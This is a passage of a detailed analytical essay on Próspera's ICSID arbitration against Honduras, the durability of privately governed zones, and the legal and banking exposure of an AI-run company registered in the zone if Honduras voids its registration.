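This last point relies on hindsight. In December 2022 the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the zones was still favourable, and the judges who later overturned it were divided, so it was not obvious that the claimants would lose. This matters only for the claim under the stability agreement, where the tribunal relied on futility alone. For the treaty claims, the waiver is enough by itself.

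Honduras would have gained little from winning. It conceded that the requirement would not apply if the claimants used the United Nations arbitration rules, which CAFTA-DR also allows. They could have filed again under those rules, although the treaty's three-year deadline for complaints about the April 2022 decrees was only about two months away.

### Six more objections

On 7 January 2026, in the last weeks of Castro's presidency, Honduras asked the tribunal to split the case and decide six further objections first. The tribunal refused on 19 March, in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026). Honduras can still win on any of the six, but the tribunal will consider them together with the merits.

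The first objection concerns national security. CAFTA-DR allows a state to take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves a lot to the state's own judgment. Honduras argues that the tribunal therefore has no jurisdiction over any of the dispute. The tribunal provisionally decided that the objection should be considered with the merits, and that it might not affect the claims under the stability agreement. To succeed, Honduras will probably have to explain how a small business zone threatened its security. Its best evidence is the law that gave such zones their own police, prosecutors and prisons.

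Honduras also says that Próspera was not set up as the ZEDE law required, so the companies never had a lawful investment to protect. This could be a serious problem for them if, for example, the land did not qualify for the route that avoids a plebiscite. But CAMP certified the zone, and Honduran authorities dealt with it for more than four years before the repeal. The tribunal would not decide the point in isolation because Honduras's own conduct at the time might be relevant.

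Even if Honduras won on the other four objections, part of the case would remain. The tribunal was also clearly tired of delay. It counted six stages the case might go through if it agreed to the split, and noted that Honduras had reserved the right to raise more objections.

Honduras did better in another ICSID case, where the tribunal decided in October 2026 that it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim by the Mexican company JLL Capital, according to Sarmiento (2026), in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*. Mexico is not a party to CAFTA-DR, so this result is poor evidence of how the Próspera case will end.

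The Próspera tribunal was reportedly due to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did.

### Leaving ICSID and coming back

On 24 February 2024, less than a month after the Próspera tribunal was formed, Honduras gave notice that it was leaving the ICSID Convention. The withdrawal took effect on 25 August. It could not end the claim, though many people took it as an attempt to do so. Under article 72 of the convention, leaving does not affect obligations arising from consent given before the notice. Honduras had offered its consent in CAFTA-DR, and the claimants accepted the offer when they filed their case in December 2022. From then on, neither side could withdraw its consent alone.

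Leaving did not prevent new claims either. Honduras stayed in CAFTA-DR, so an American investor could still have filed one under the United Nations arbitration rules. To stop such claims, Honduras would have had to leave or renegotiate the trade agreement, which would have affected its exports far more.

President Asfura signed the convention again in Washington on 6 March 2026. According to ICSID (2026), he said that rejoining would give investors the predictability they require. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported that Honduras completed ratification in July. Its membership took effect on 16 August. Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) describes the return as a way to attract and keep investment.

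Honduras's return to the convention changes almost nothing in law for the Próspera case, since the convention had continued to apply to it. The political effect may be larger, because the government has just told investors it will respect arbitration and would embarrass itself by refusing to pay an award a year or two later. This gives the claimants some leverage in a settlement. But the return does not mean that Honduras has accepted the claim. The tribunal ruled on Honduras's request to split the case almost two months after Asfura took office, so his government had evidently not withdrawn the request.

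### What an award could and could not do

The claimants would rather have their zone than the money. They first ask the tribunal to order Honduras to recognise their rights for the whole period of guaranteed stability, stop interfering, and compensate them for the years already lost. CAFTA-DR allows a tribunal to order the return of property, but the award must let the state pay damages instead. The arbitration clause in the stability agreement covers only claims for money. Honduras can therefore always choose to pay and keep the zone legally closed.

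If the arbitrators told Honduras to recognise the zone or pay $1.63 billion, a president friendly to the zone might well prefer recognition. But the Supreme Court's ruling, which the arbitrators cannot overturn, might still prevent it.

An award of money would be much harder for Honduras to avoid. Honduras could ask a separate ICSID committee to annul it, but only on narrow grounds, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers or a serious breach of procedure. An ordinary mistake about the law is not enough. Unless the award is annulled, each of the convention's more than 150 members must treat the financial part like a final judgment of its own courts. The claimants could take it to a court in New York or Madrid without arguing the case again.

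An award would be hard to collect, because states keep their immunity for embassies, military property and usually central bank reserves, so a creditor has to find commercial assets abroad. The Canadian mining company Crystallex won about $1.2 billion against Venezuela in 2016. Almost ten years later it was still in a Delaware court, waiting to be paid from the sale of shares in the parent company of the oil refiner Citgo. Honduras has no foreign asset like Citgo, which makes seizure less of a threat. But it needs to borrow, and an unpaid award would worry lenders.

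The claimants also want interest on any award until it is paid, at four percentage points above a standard US overnight rate, compounded annually. At a total rate of 8 percent, a debt of $1.63 billion would grow by about $130 million in the first year, more than three-quarters of what they say they invested in the zone. Most of the principal, about $1.3 billion, would go to Honduras Próspera Inc. and the rest to St. John's Bay. The companies that other people have registered in the zone are not parties to the case and would receive nothing from it.

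## How durable are privately governed zones against their host states?

Any investor in a charter city faces what economists call the commitment problem. A government can attract investors by promising them low taxes and their own rules, but once they have built, it may gain more by breaking the promise. Investors can foresee this, so they may stay away even when the deal would have benefited both sides.

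Próspera's taxes show how much a host state could gain by ending a zone's autonomy. A company with $1 million in revenue pays $10,000 in business tax in the zone, and Honduras gets $1,200 of it. With a profit of $200,000, the same company would owe $50,000 at the ordinary Honduran rate, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about 25 percent. If the company would stay in Honduras either way, ending the autonomy would bring the treasury another $48,800 a year. If it came only because of the zone, Honduras would lose the $1,200 and any jobs the company provided.

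Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described what he called the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand generous terms before it invests. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise the royalties.

The theory that governments seize zones for their money does not fit Honduras well, because the zones there had little to take. When Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro in November 2021, the Charter Cities Institute, a think tank that supports such projects, believed that none of the country's three zones had more than 100 residents. Castro gained votes by opposing the zones, but ending them could not have raised much money. Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about Hong Kong in 2021, arguing that China acted to keep its autocratic rule and already had as much of the city's money as it wanted. A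 zone's profits give a greedy government a reason to leave it alone, but they offer much less protection against a government with political reasons to close it.

The economist Lant Pritchett doubts that charter cities can solve the commitment problem where they would be most useful, because a country with bad institutions will break its promises to a zone, and one that can keep them for decades probably has decent institutions already. Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, replied in Cato Unbound's *Charter Cities Aren’t Necessarily Last Resorts* (2018) that economists exaggerate the problem, since private developers are building dozens of multi-billion-dollar cities around the world. But most of those developers only need secure title to their land, whereas a zone with its own company law and courts needs the host state to keep giving up a power it could use itself.

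### How founders try to bind the host state

Honduras's Congress unanimously repealed the law behind its privately governed zones five months after Castro's victory, even though the country had relied first on constitutional entrenchment to protect them. Repeal required two-thirds of Congress, and Astral Codex Ten noted in 2021 that the law had passed with 78 percent, so opinion would have to turn overwhelmingly against it. The ten-year transition was meant to outlast any one hostile government. Just after the election, the Charter Cities Institute took some comfort that Castro's party lacked the votes for repeal.

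A two-thirds rule can't protect a law from repeal if enough of its supporters turn against it. Members of the National Party, which had created the zones, also voted to repeal them. Melvin Rosales, a National Party politician on Roatán, called the arrangements "legal, but not constitutional". The Honduran Bar Association and the main business association shared that view, according to a 2022 news story on the website of the law firm Crowell & Moring. With both groups doubting the law, few politicians had much reason to defend it.

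Treaty damages work differently, because the state can still break its promise but has to pay compensation if it does. That prospect seems to restrain officials. Fernando García, Castro's commissioner against the zones, said in Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* that the government was wary of acting against Próspera because of the arbitration claim. Nicholas Dranias, the company's general counsel, has said such claims can "create the right incentives for good behavior", while critics call the same effect regulatory chill.

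But the threat of a claim did not prevent the repeal, perhaps partly because any payment would come much later. Castro's government took credit for the repeal in April 2022. More than four years later, the tribunal has not decided whether Honduras is liable, and Castro has left office. If Honduras owes anything, a later government will have to pay it with taxpayers' money. Vanessa Cárdenas, a leader of the village council in Crawfish Rock, beside Próspera, pointed out to Inside Climate News that some of those taxpayers live there.

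Romer wanted a foreign government to guarantee a charter city's rules. Fuller, in *Charter Cities*, imagines Kenya chartering a new coastal city with Mauritius as one of the guarantors. Kenyans could fill most of the court and police posts, while the guarantors made sure everyone followed the rules. Mauritius itself has a modest version of this arrangement, since its final court of appeal is the Privy Council in London. A Mauritian government therefore cannot quietly take over the whole court system, and Britain needs no officials on the island.

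The people of the host country have to accept the guarantor, though, and in a former colony a foreign guarantee that reassures investors can alarm voters. Madagascar's president, Marc Ravalomanana, was interested in a charter city on Romer's model. According to Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019), opponents called him a traitor, and violent riots broke out where the cities were to be built.

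Próspera had no guarantor, so it looked for support in Washington, though that support could also change with elections. Brimen spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbying and presented the project as a bulwark against socialism, according to Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*. Dozens of lawmakers wrote to the Biden administration, calling for sanctions and an end to aid if Castro did not stop. The US ambassador publicly criticised Castro's investment policies. But dozens of Democrats in Congress wanted the administration to intervene on the other side, and in 2024 the administration was still declining to comment on the case.

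Donald Trump backed Nasry Asfura, who won Honduras's 2025 election. Utopia in Beta's *Playing the long game* credits Asfura's victory and his embrace of the zones with "securing Prospera's future". That judgment now looks premature, since the state attorney accused two Próspera officials of treason less than nine months into Asfura's term.

Lutter also suggests giving the host country's elite a stake, for example by having them own land or build factories in the zone. This works while those people hold power. In Honduras, the zones' main champion was Juan Orlando Hernández, who was president until January 2022 and was later convicted of drug trafficking in a US court. Próspera says it has no connection to any corruption. Even so, voters could punish Hernández by voting against his zones.

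Jobs also give poorer people a stake in a zone. Próspera hired people from Crawfish Rock, and some of them defended it. When the village council hosted government ministers in 2023 without inviting the company, Próspera's supporters turned up, and the meeting ended in a brawl that left Cárdenas with a bloody nose. But the village had only a few hundred people, too few to make much difference to Castro, who needed votes from the whole country.

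Most Hondurans had seen no benefit from the zones by 2021. Astral Codex Ten expressed surprise that Honduras had not held out for more than 12 percent of the zones' low taxes. In May 2021, six months before the election, Congress widened the tax breaks for investors, according to Tercera Información. CSIS's *This Time, Try Supporting Honduran Democracy* cites estimates that by 2026 the exemptions would cost as much as all current import taxes bring in. That figure must assume enormous growth, because three zones with a few hundred residents between them could not cost nearly that much. But the zones' supporters could not point to any large benefit.

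### Zones that lasted and zones that did not

The longest-lived zones mostly belong to the government that could abolish them.

| Zone | Source of authority | How long it has lasted | What kept or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | China's central government | 46 years, since 1980 | National leaders wanted it and control it |
| Dubai International Financial Centre | The constitution and federal law of the United Arab Emirates, and Dubai's ruler | 22 years, since 2004 | The ruler gains from its success |
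| Hong Kong | A 1984 treaty between Britain and China, and a Chinese law | Political autonomy for 23 of the promised 50 years; commercial autonomy continues | Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020 |
| Próspera | The Honduran Constitution and the ZEDE statute | A little over four years from certification to repeal; still open | Congress and the Supreme Court removed its legal basis, but nobody has closed it |
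| Ciudad Morazán | The same Honduran law | Still open in April 2025, three years after the repeal | The repeal drove away large employers, but tenants stayed |
| Orquídea | The same Honduran law | Exporting by late 2021; later status unclear | The repeal left it in limbo, though a farm needs little autonomy |

Lutter recommends Shenzhen as a model for charter cities. It may be a good model for economic growth, but it is poor evidence that a private developer can rely on a government. The Communist Party appoints Shenzhen's leaders, so the city has never had to rely on a promise from a rival power. When conservatives in the party criticised the special zones, Deng Xiaoping toured the south in 1992 and backed the zones.

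Dubai's financial centre similarly depends on its ruler. In 2021 the ruler abolished the centre's arbitration institute by decree and gave its role to another body in Dubai, although companies had named the old one in their contracts. Investors can be fairly confident that the centre will survive, because the ruler wants it to, but less confident that each institution inside it will. According to Astral Codex Ten, Próspera recruited a former head of the centre's authority as an adviser, who could bring experience but not a ruler's protection.

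China promised Britain in a treaty that Hong Kong's system would stay unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Fuller mentions the treaty as a precedent for keeping a city's charter in force after control changes hands. In 2020 Beijing bypassed the local legislature and imposed a national security law that ended most organised opposition. Britain called this a breach and offered many residents a path to citizenship, but the treaty provides no court to hear complaints and no penalty for violations. Still, Hong Kong kept its own currency, company law and common-law courts, so the promise held much better for commercial law than for press freedom.

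Ciudad Morazán and Orquídea had the same legal protection as Próspera but far less publicity. Morazán lies outside the industrial city of Choloma. Its owner, the Italian businessman Massimo Mazzone, rents homes and workspaces to Hondurans on three-month leases, and the zone has no elected council. In 2021 Astral Codex Ten joked that nobody had noticed Morazán enough to get angry. Congress repealed the law for every zone at once, so Morazán's low profile did not protect it.

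Ciudad Morazán had 200 residents by 2023, against a planned 9,000, according to Good Authority. Morazán says on its website that all the large companies due to move in cancelled or paused their plans because of the new government's hostility. Families took up some of the space instead. Morazán's managers said in interviews for the Independent Institute's *Honduras’ Charter City Experiment* that they feared the government could seize the project at any time, and they had effectively stopped work. Próspera's managers were less worried because they had more money and were on a remote island.

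Ciudad Morazán's *Groups of People Hurt by Honduras Radical Supreme Court* (2024) still reported more than 20 companies in the zone. Mazzone had not brought an arbitration claim but had not ruled one out, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*. In March 2024 he told the government, "Let us work, or shut us down and face international consequences." Morazán has stayed open without a claim of its own, which suggests that Próspera's claim is not the only reason Honduras has left the zones alone. The government may also have worried about provoking a second claim.

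Orquídea, near the southern city of Choluteca, consists of greenhouses that grow peppers and tomatoes for export. After the repeal, someone there told a reporter that "we are all in limbo", according to a story carried by The Independent. Good Authority counted only two Honduran charter cities still operating in April 2025 and did not mention what had happened to Orquídea. Of the three zones, Orquídea could probably have switched to an ordinary Honduran free zone most easily, because a vegetable exporter benefits from relief from customs duties but hardly needs its own contract law.

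Próspera could have tried to switch to another Honduran regime too. García told Inside Climate News that he asked the zones what concessions they would want in place of their special status, but made no progress. Próspera says that it sought negotiations and received no response, and that no other Honduran regime offers similar stability. Thibault Serlet, a researcher at a consultancy on economic zones, thought Próspera might make more money as a hotel development, because that would remove the uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025) notes that Próspera's buildings can stand, and people can live in them, under ordinary Honduran law. It describes the company's strategy as waiting for a friendlier government and court while pursuing the arbitration. Waiting should suit a landowner better than the owner of a company that exists only under the zone's law.

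### The arithmetic of a 50-year promise

Honduras Próspera says the state guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability. If a host state had a constant 2 percent chance of ending a zone's autonomy each year, the zone's chance of remaining autonomous for 50 years would be 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Time until the odds of survival fall to one half |
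|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 34 years |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 14 years |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 years |

A zone has at least even odds of lasting 50 years only if the risk of its host state ending it is below about 1.4 percent a year. A business that expects to recover its costs in three years can tolerate a much higher risk, since even at 10 percent a year the zone has a 73 percent chance of lasting that long.

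The Honduran repeal alone is not enough to tell which row of the table is right. The ZEDE law was in force for about 8.6 years, from September 2013 to April 2022, which suggests a repeal risk of roughly 12 percent a year. But even if the true risk was only 2 percent a year, there was a 16 percent chance of repeal within that time, so the repeal may have been bad luck. A 95 percent confidence interval based on this one case runs from about 0.3 percent to 35 percent a year. A zone's chance of lasting 50 years would be 86 percent at the low end of that range and almost zero at the high end.

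Adding the other two Honduran zones to Próspera doesn't improve an estimate of how long such zones last, because a single vote ended the legal basis of all three. Adding Shenzhen and Dubai could make the estimate worse, because famous successes make zones look safer than they are. A list of zones by lifespan would also leave out Madagascar's charter city, which never opened.

The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. Honduras holds a general election every four years, so at least 12 in half a century. If each has a 20 percent chance of producing a government that ends them, the zones have about a 7 percent chance of surviving 12 elections. The risk may also change as a zone ages. It should rise under Vernon's theory, as investors put more money into things they cannot move, but fall under Lutter's argument about elites, as more powerful people come to depend on the zone. There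 have been too few charter cities to tell which effect is larger.

How long a zone lasts also depends on what counts as its end. The ZEDE statute lasted less than nine years, but Próspera is still registering companies almost nine years after CAMP certified it. Conversely, the Charter Cities Institute warned in 2021 that a hostile government could use inspections and audits to deprive a zone of investment without repealing any law.

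### Would a zone last longer if more people had agreed to it?

Luisa Connor, who leads the village council in Crawfish Rock, and Cárdenas thought the foreigners who visited their village were planning another hotel. By September 2020, more than two and a half years after CAMP certified Próspera, villagers had learned that it was a ZEDE, according to Inside Climate News. Próspera says that more than 90 percent of the village voted for the project. Opponents told Astral Codex Ten's sources that the voters did not know what kind of project it was.

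The villagers mainly feared losing their land, because the law let the state expropriate property for a zone. Along the north coast, developers had already pushed Garifuna communities, whose ancestors include escaped African slaves, off land they regarded as theirs. In 2012, reports that the first charter city would include Garifuna land caused an outcry. Its developer, Michael Strong, says the reports were false and that the company planned to buy titled ranch land. In the south, residents of Las Tapias, near Orquídea's greenhouses, wanted the jobs but also worried about their homes, according to a 2021 Daily Herald story.

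Próspera passed a resolution in August 2020 barring itself from expropriating land, and CAMP adopted a similar rule for all the zones. The Charter Cities Institute says no zone ever took anyone's land. But Connor asked, "If they don't obey the central government, what would they do to us?" The council could repeal its resolution, and the villagers have no treaty to rely on.

Other disputes had already damaged trust. Crawfish Rock lost its running water in 2019, and Próspera connected the village to its own tank. Villagers called the price unfair, and the company later shut off the supply when it heard they were trying to repair their old system, according to the story on Crowell & Moring's website. In September 2020 the village council asked Brimen not to hold a public meeting during the pandemic. He replied in a voice message to Cárdenas's mother that the two women "can end up in jail".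 He held the meeting anyway, and it ended in a scuffle. The company says the meeting was outdoors, with social distancing, and that people needed the information.

Opposition spread well beyond the island. Town meetings in La Ceiba, Tela, Trujillo and at least five other places declared their communities free of ZEDEs, according to PBI Canada's *Honduran government repeals ZEDEs law* (2022). Próspera now wants to build its mainland site in La Ceiba.

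Some supporters of charter cities accept that the lack of consent contributed to the law's repeal. After the repeal, the Charter Cities Institute called the law a "house of cards that's always an election away from repeal". The institute blamed the 2009 coup that preceded the zones, the removal of the judges, and an oversight committee full of foreign conservatives and libertarians. It also thought Hondurans should have led the projects wherever possible. The institute had advised Morazán and wanted the zones to survive, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

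It is hard to say how much difference consent alone would have made. Castro won by a wide margin after years of scandal around Hernández, and might have won without mentioning the zones. Shenzhen and Dubai's financial centre have lasted for decades although nobody voted for either. The claim that zones created without consent are more likely to be repealed is therefore much stronger for countries where voters can remove the government.

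Supporters of Próspera reply that everyone who lives in the zone has consented. Astral Codex Ten says that the site was empty, that the company checked its title to the land for past expropriations, and that an unhappy resident could walk about 500 feet into ordinary Honduras. Honduran governments, by contrast, had taken land along that coast for decades. Ariel Webster, who grew up in Crawfish Rock and does not work for the zone, told Inside Climate News that Próspera had helped people there.

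Residents' signed consent is a good answer to the charge that Próspera forces people to live under its rules, but a weaker answer to the concerns of neighbours, who signed nothing. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a rich city around Crawfish Rock could push up rents, and that tenants elsewhere could end up inside the zone if their landlord sold to it. Residents' signatures also don't settle whether Hondurans as a whole agreed to give up the power to make laws there. Voters' consent probably matters more to the zone's survival than residents' consent, because voters choose the Congress that can repeal the law.

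Developers are still announcing projects before they have local agreement. In July 2026 an American company, New Land LLC, was advertising Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, an autonomous business zone in La Mosquitia, where indigenous communities hold collective land titles. Residents said nobody had formally consulted them, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026). Rolando Eude, president of a local indigenous council, defended the plan as economic development and said it was not a ZEDE. Part of the project's website went offline soon after the criticism began.

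## What would happen to an AI-run company if the host state moved against its zone?

Próspera warns its users that their companies may not survive. Its legal stability disclaimer, last updated on 4 July 2025, lists "residences, registries, legal entities, business operations" among the things at risk from the repeal and the 2024 ruling, along with contracts, property and the zone's power to tax and regulate. If Honduras acted on the ruling, an AI-run company would probably lose its legal existence there and might also lose its bank accounts, but the software that runs it could keep operating for months.

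Anyone who uses Próspera's services gives up the right to sue the developer, the zone, the service provider or the insurer over anything the Honduran state does to the zone. Users also promise to cover those parties' losses and legal fees from claims connected with their own use of the zone. For example, if a customer sued the registrar because a translation company turned out not to exist, the company's owner could have to pay the registrar's lawyers.

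The disclaimer lists every company it protects, which shows where the developer's group registers its businesses. Six are registered in Delaware, Texas and Wyoming, four are ordinary Honduran corporations, and seven are zone companies, some of which have a counterpart elsewhere. Motus LLC, the trustee of the zone's revenue, makes payments through Motus Wyoming LLC, which is registered with the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. There may be ordinary commercial reasons for this arrangement, but a tenant could sensibly copy it, because an American company would still exist if it lost its registration in the zone.

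Two of the seven zone companies are the registry operator and the insurer of last resort. A ruling that voided every company in the zone would void them too, so a tenant could lose its registration and its insurer on the same day.

### What a company loses with its registration

According to Honduras Próspera, the Honduran tax authority has already told the zone's suppliers that the repeal ended the legal recognition of companies registered there.

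On that view, the owners lose their limited liability. If an LLC has $30,000 and owes a supplier $90,000, the supplier can try to collect the other $60,000 from its owners, or from whoever signed the contract.

The company also loses its standing in court, so a customer outside the zone who owes it money can refuse to pay and argue that the creditor does not exist.

Landowners are in an especially awkward position because they moved their land from the national register to the zone's under a regulation that has no procedure for moving it back, and the repeal decrees voided every rule derived from the ZEDE law. A software company can avoid this problem by not owning land.

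A Honduran court might not go that far. Many legal systems let a badly formed company that has already been trading finish its business as an irregular company, with the people behind it liable for its debts. According to Honduras Próspera, the zone's developer, the Supreme Court also said in its 2024 judgment that investments and property rights were protected, and that "companies constituted in good faith that intended to become ZEDEs" would come under ordinary Honduran law. The developer calls the quoted wording incomprehensible because a company cannot become a zone. That criticism is fair, but an official who wanted an orderly ending could use the passage to let tenants register again as ordinary Honduran companies.

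A human owner could sign the new papers and argue that they had acted in good faith. An ownerless firm would have nobody to apply on its behalf, and ordinary Honduran law now requires companies to identify their beneficial owners.

Moving the dispute abroad may not help the company. Courts usually decide whether a foreign company exists by looking at the law of the place where it was formed. For a Próspera company, a foreign judge would have to choose between the zone's registrar and the Supreme Court of Honduras, and would probably follow the Supreme Court. English law has a partial exception for companies from territories that Britain does not recognise as states, provided a settled court system applies the local law. But Próspera lies inside a recognised state whose highest court has ruled against it.

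### Would the trade treaty protect a tenant?

Companies that other people registered would receive nothing from the developer's claim, so they would have to bring separate claims. No tribunal has decided whether CAFTA-DR protects an AI-run company in a zone. This analysis is based on the treaty texts, which arbitrators could read differently.

CAFTA-DR protects an "investor of a Party" who has an investment in another member country. The investor can be a citizen or an enterprise, and an enterprise has the nationality of the country under whose law it is organised. The definition contains nothing about who manages the enterprise. An investment is an asset with features such as committed capital, an expectation of profit or some risk.

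The ICSID Convention also requires the claimant to be a national of a member state other than the one it is suing. A company must have that nationality both when the parties consent to arbitration and when ICSID registers the case. In the developer's case, the two dates were about six weeks apart.

| Firm in the zone | Who could claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LLC owned by an American | The owner | Showing a lawful investment in Honduras, especially after the 2024 ruling |
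| LLC owned by a Wyoming company that an AI system runs | The Wyoming company | The same, and Honduras may exclude some shell companies |
| Ownerless LLC formed in the zone | Nobody | It has no foreign investor behind it |

The American owner can claim in her own name, so her case does not depend entirely on whether the LLC still exists. She could point to the money and equipment she put into it. If she is also a Honduran citizen, the ICSID Convention excludes her. CAFTA-DR offers other arbitration rules, as Globalized Americas explains, but the United States argued in a case against the Dominican Republic that a dual national's status under the treaty depends on her dominant and effective nationality.

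The investor's investment has to be in Honduras for the treaty to cover it, which is a problem for an online business. If the company keeps its money in Panama and its servers in Virginia, it may have nothing in Honduras except a registration. In *Sargeant Petroleum v. Dominican Republic*, the United States cited a footnote in the treaty under which a licence that creates no rights in domestic law does not count as an investment. It added that ordinary sales contracts usually don't count either. Since the 2024 ruling, Honduras can argue that a Próspera registration creates no rights at all.

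The United States also argued that the treaty protects only investments that complied with the host state's law when the investor made them, apart from trivial breaches. An owner who formed a company in 2019 has a good answer, because the Supreme Court had upheld the ZEDE law by then. The answer is much weaker for an owner who formed one in 2026. She could cite the agreement that a Honduran minister signed with the zone that July, but Honduras would point to the disclaimer in which she accepted the risk. The disclaimer would not bar her claim, because it releases Próspera's group and not Honduras, but it would make it hard for her to argue that she expected the law to stay stable.

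Under the treaty, she would also have to bring her claim within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, of the breach and the loss. The United States argued that later acts in the same series do not restart this period. For the September 2024 ruling, the deadline would be September 2027, or perhaps November 2027 if the period runs from the judgment's official publication. If officials later seized her company's equipment, she could argue that the seizure was a separate injury with its own deadline.

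**The Wyoming company.** CAFTA-DR defines an enterprise as "any entity constituted or organized under applicable law", so an AI manager should not disqualify it. The danger is article 10.12.2, which lets Honduras deny the treaty's benefits if two conditions are both met:

- The company has no substantial business activities in any member country other than Honduras.
- People or companies from Honduras, or from a country outside the treaty, own or control it.

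A Wyoming company owned by an American is therefore safe from this clause even if it is a shell, but one owned by a German is safe only if it does real business in the United States or another member country. The United States has said that a company with its central administration in the country where it was formed should not count as a shell. It is unclear where the central administration would be for a company whose only manager is software on rented servers.

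If the Wyoming company has no human owner, the clause, read literally, would not let Honduras exclude it. An AI system is not a person of any nationality, so no person of the wrong nationality owns or controls the company. I doubt a tribunal would be comfortable with that, since the clause exists to keep out what the United States calls "free rider" investors, which qualify only as a formality. The company would also have to prove that it still existed under Wyoming law after its last member left.

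If an ownerless zone company has any nationality, it is Honduran, and it cannot use the treaty against its own state. It also has no foreign owner who could claim for the loss. It might be able to submit arguments in the developer's case as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a tribunal information, but an amicus receives no damages. In May 2026, ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* invited any outside "person or entity" to apply, though the tribunal had refused three such requests in January 2025, at least for the time being.

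Even a strong treaty claim would be too expensive for most tenants. These cases commonly cost each side millions of dollars, so a company that lost $200,000 would need to join with others or find an outside funder. Honduras's return to ICSID restores claimants' most enforceable route, but the country could leave again. Civil society, Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026).

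### Who controls the bank account and the servers?

An AI-run company can have a good legal argument against the host state and still be unable to pay its bills. Almost everything it uses each day comes from outside the zone.

| What the firm needs | Who controls it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Banks, mostly foreign ones, and their regulators | Cryptocurrency, while suppliers accept it |
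| Identity checks | Banks and payment companies | A wallet the firm holds itself, which needs no check |
| Honduran tax number | The national tax authority | A foreign parent company's number, for foreign accounts |
| Computing | Cloud and AI companies | Another provider, or the firm's own machines |
| Power and network links on Roatán | Utilities and carriers under Honduran regulation | Servers abroad |
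| Customers | The customers, and the payment services they use | Customers who pay in cryptocurrency and don't check the register |

In June 2022, two months after the repeal, the Honduran bank Ficohsa froze the accounts of one of the developer's subsidiaries and began rejecting transfers from the United States to companies formed in the zone. Honduras Próspera says the bank's executives blamed pressure from the National Banks and Insurance Commission, the country's financial regulator, but refused to put this in writing. That account comes from a party to a lawsuit and is weak evidence of what the regulator did, but the freeze would matter to a tenant whoever ordered it. The tax authority also refuses to process tax numbers for zone companies, which makes local accounts harder to open.

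Próspera now refers its companies to banks abroad. Frazee's *Banking & Payments* lists two traditional banks: Tower Bank, in Panama, and Arival Bank, which holds a Puerto Rican licence, according to its *Multi-entity management*. The Honduran regulator has little direct power over either bank, but both check who their customers are. Frazee's *Open a Towerbank Account* tells applicants to complete an identity form and arrange an introductory call. Arival Bank's *Apply online with ease* asks for a government photo ID and the company's formation documents.

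Mainstream payment companies are no easier for an AI agent. Revolut's *Documents needed to open a Business account* includes a video selfie, the certificate of incorporation, and a list of directors and shareholders with more than 25 percent. An agent could fill in most of the forms, but it would need a human for the selfie. If Honduras voided the registry, the certificate would be of very little use the next time a bank reviewed the account.

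Even companies from an undisputed registry have trouble with banks. Estonia, an EU member, also lets foreigners form companies online. In a survey by its e-Residency programme, three-fifths of the respondents without a bank account had applied for one and failed. Another fifth had had an account closed by the bank or payment company. Honduras Próspera has persuaded some financial technology companies, including OneSafe, to serve the zone's businesses. But Chirag Shah, who directs the zone's financial authority, testified that some firms there failed because they could not "gain admission into the global financial environment".

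Cryptocurrency removes some of these obstacles. Próspera says a company can have a cryptocurrency account in five minutes. The Honduran regulator has barred the country's financial institutions from holding or handling cryptocurrency, according to CoinMarketCap's *Honduras Financial Regulator Restricts Banks From Dealing in Crypto*. Jorge Colindres, the zone's Technical Secretary, told CriptoNoticias that the ban did not affect Próspera, which can set its own monetary policy. Even if he is right about the zone, a company there cannot exchange its bitcoin for lempiras at a Honduran bank. It has to use an exchange service or a foreign bank, either of which can ask the same questions about its owner.

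The choice of currency also affects whether the company's money can be frozen. Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can freeze the coins in a particular wallet, while Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. A careful owner might use a wallet that needs two approvals for each payment and keep one of the keys, so that the AI system could not spend alone.

An AI-run company in Próspera can move its servers abroad more easily than its money. An AI system can manage the company from a data centre in Virginia, where a Honduran official who wanted to switch it off would need help from the cloud provider or an American court. The company would then depend on the provider, which can close its account over an unpaid bill. Moving everything abroad also weakens any treaty claim, because the company has less in Honduras for the treaty to protect.

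A physical business can't escape so easily. Customs restrictions prevent the Circular Factory, which makes cabins in the zone, from importing some of its materials or exporting what it builds. The developer has been buying the cabins to keep the factory open. In October 2024, local officials and police chained and locked the gates of a building in the zone and demanded payment, according to Honduras Próspera. A data centre there would be just as easy to lock, and it would rely on local electricity and water, which Pineda warns are already limited in Honduras.

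### The day a $2 million company becomes void

Suppose Ruth, an American, owns a Próspera LLC that sells automated bookkeeping. An AI agent runs it. The company has $1.2 million in a Panamanian bank, $500,000 in USDC and $300,000 in bitcoin, and only the agent holds the keys to the cryptocurrency. The company owes its suppliers $400,000 and spends $40,000 a month on computing and other services. A Honduran court then declares the company's registration void.

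The LLC ends that morning, at least in Honduras. It can no longer own the $2 million, and Ruth has the best claim to it. She may also have to pay the suppliers their $400,000 herself. The Panamanian bank may not hear about the judgment for weeks, but once it does, it will probably freeze the account until someone proves who owns the money. Ruth's name is in the bank's files, so she has a reasonable chance of recovering it, perhaps after a court order. If she gets everything back and pays the suppliers, she keeps $1.6 million.

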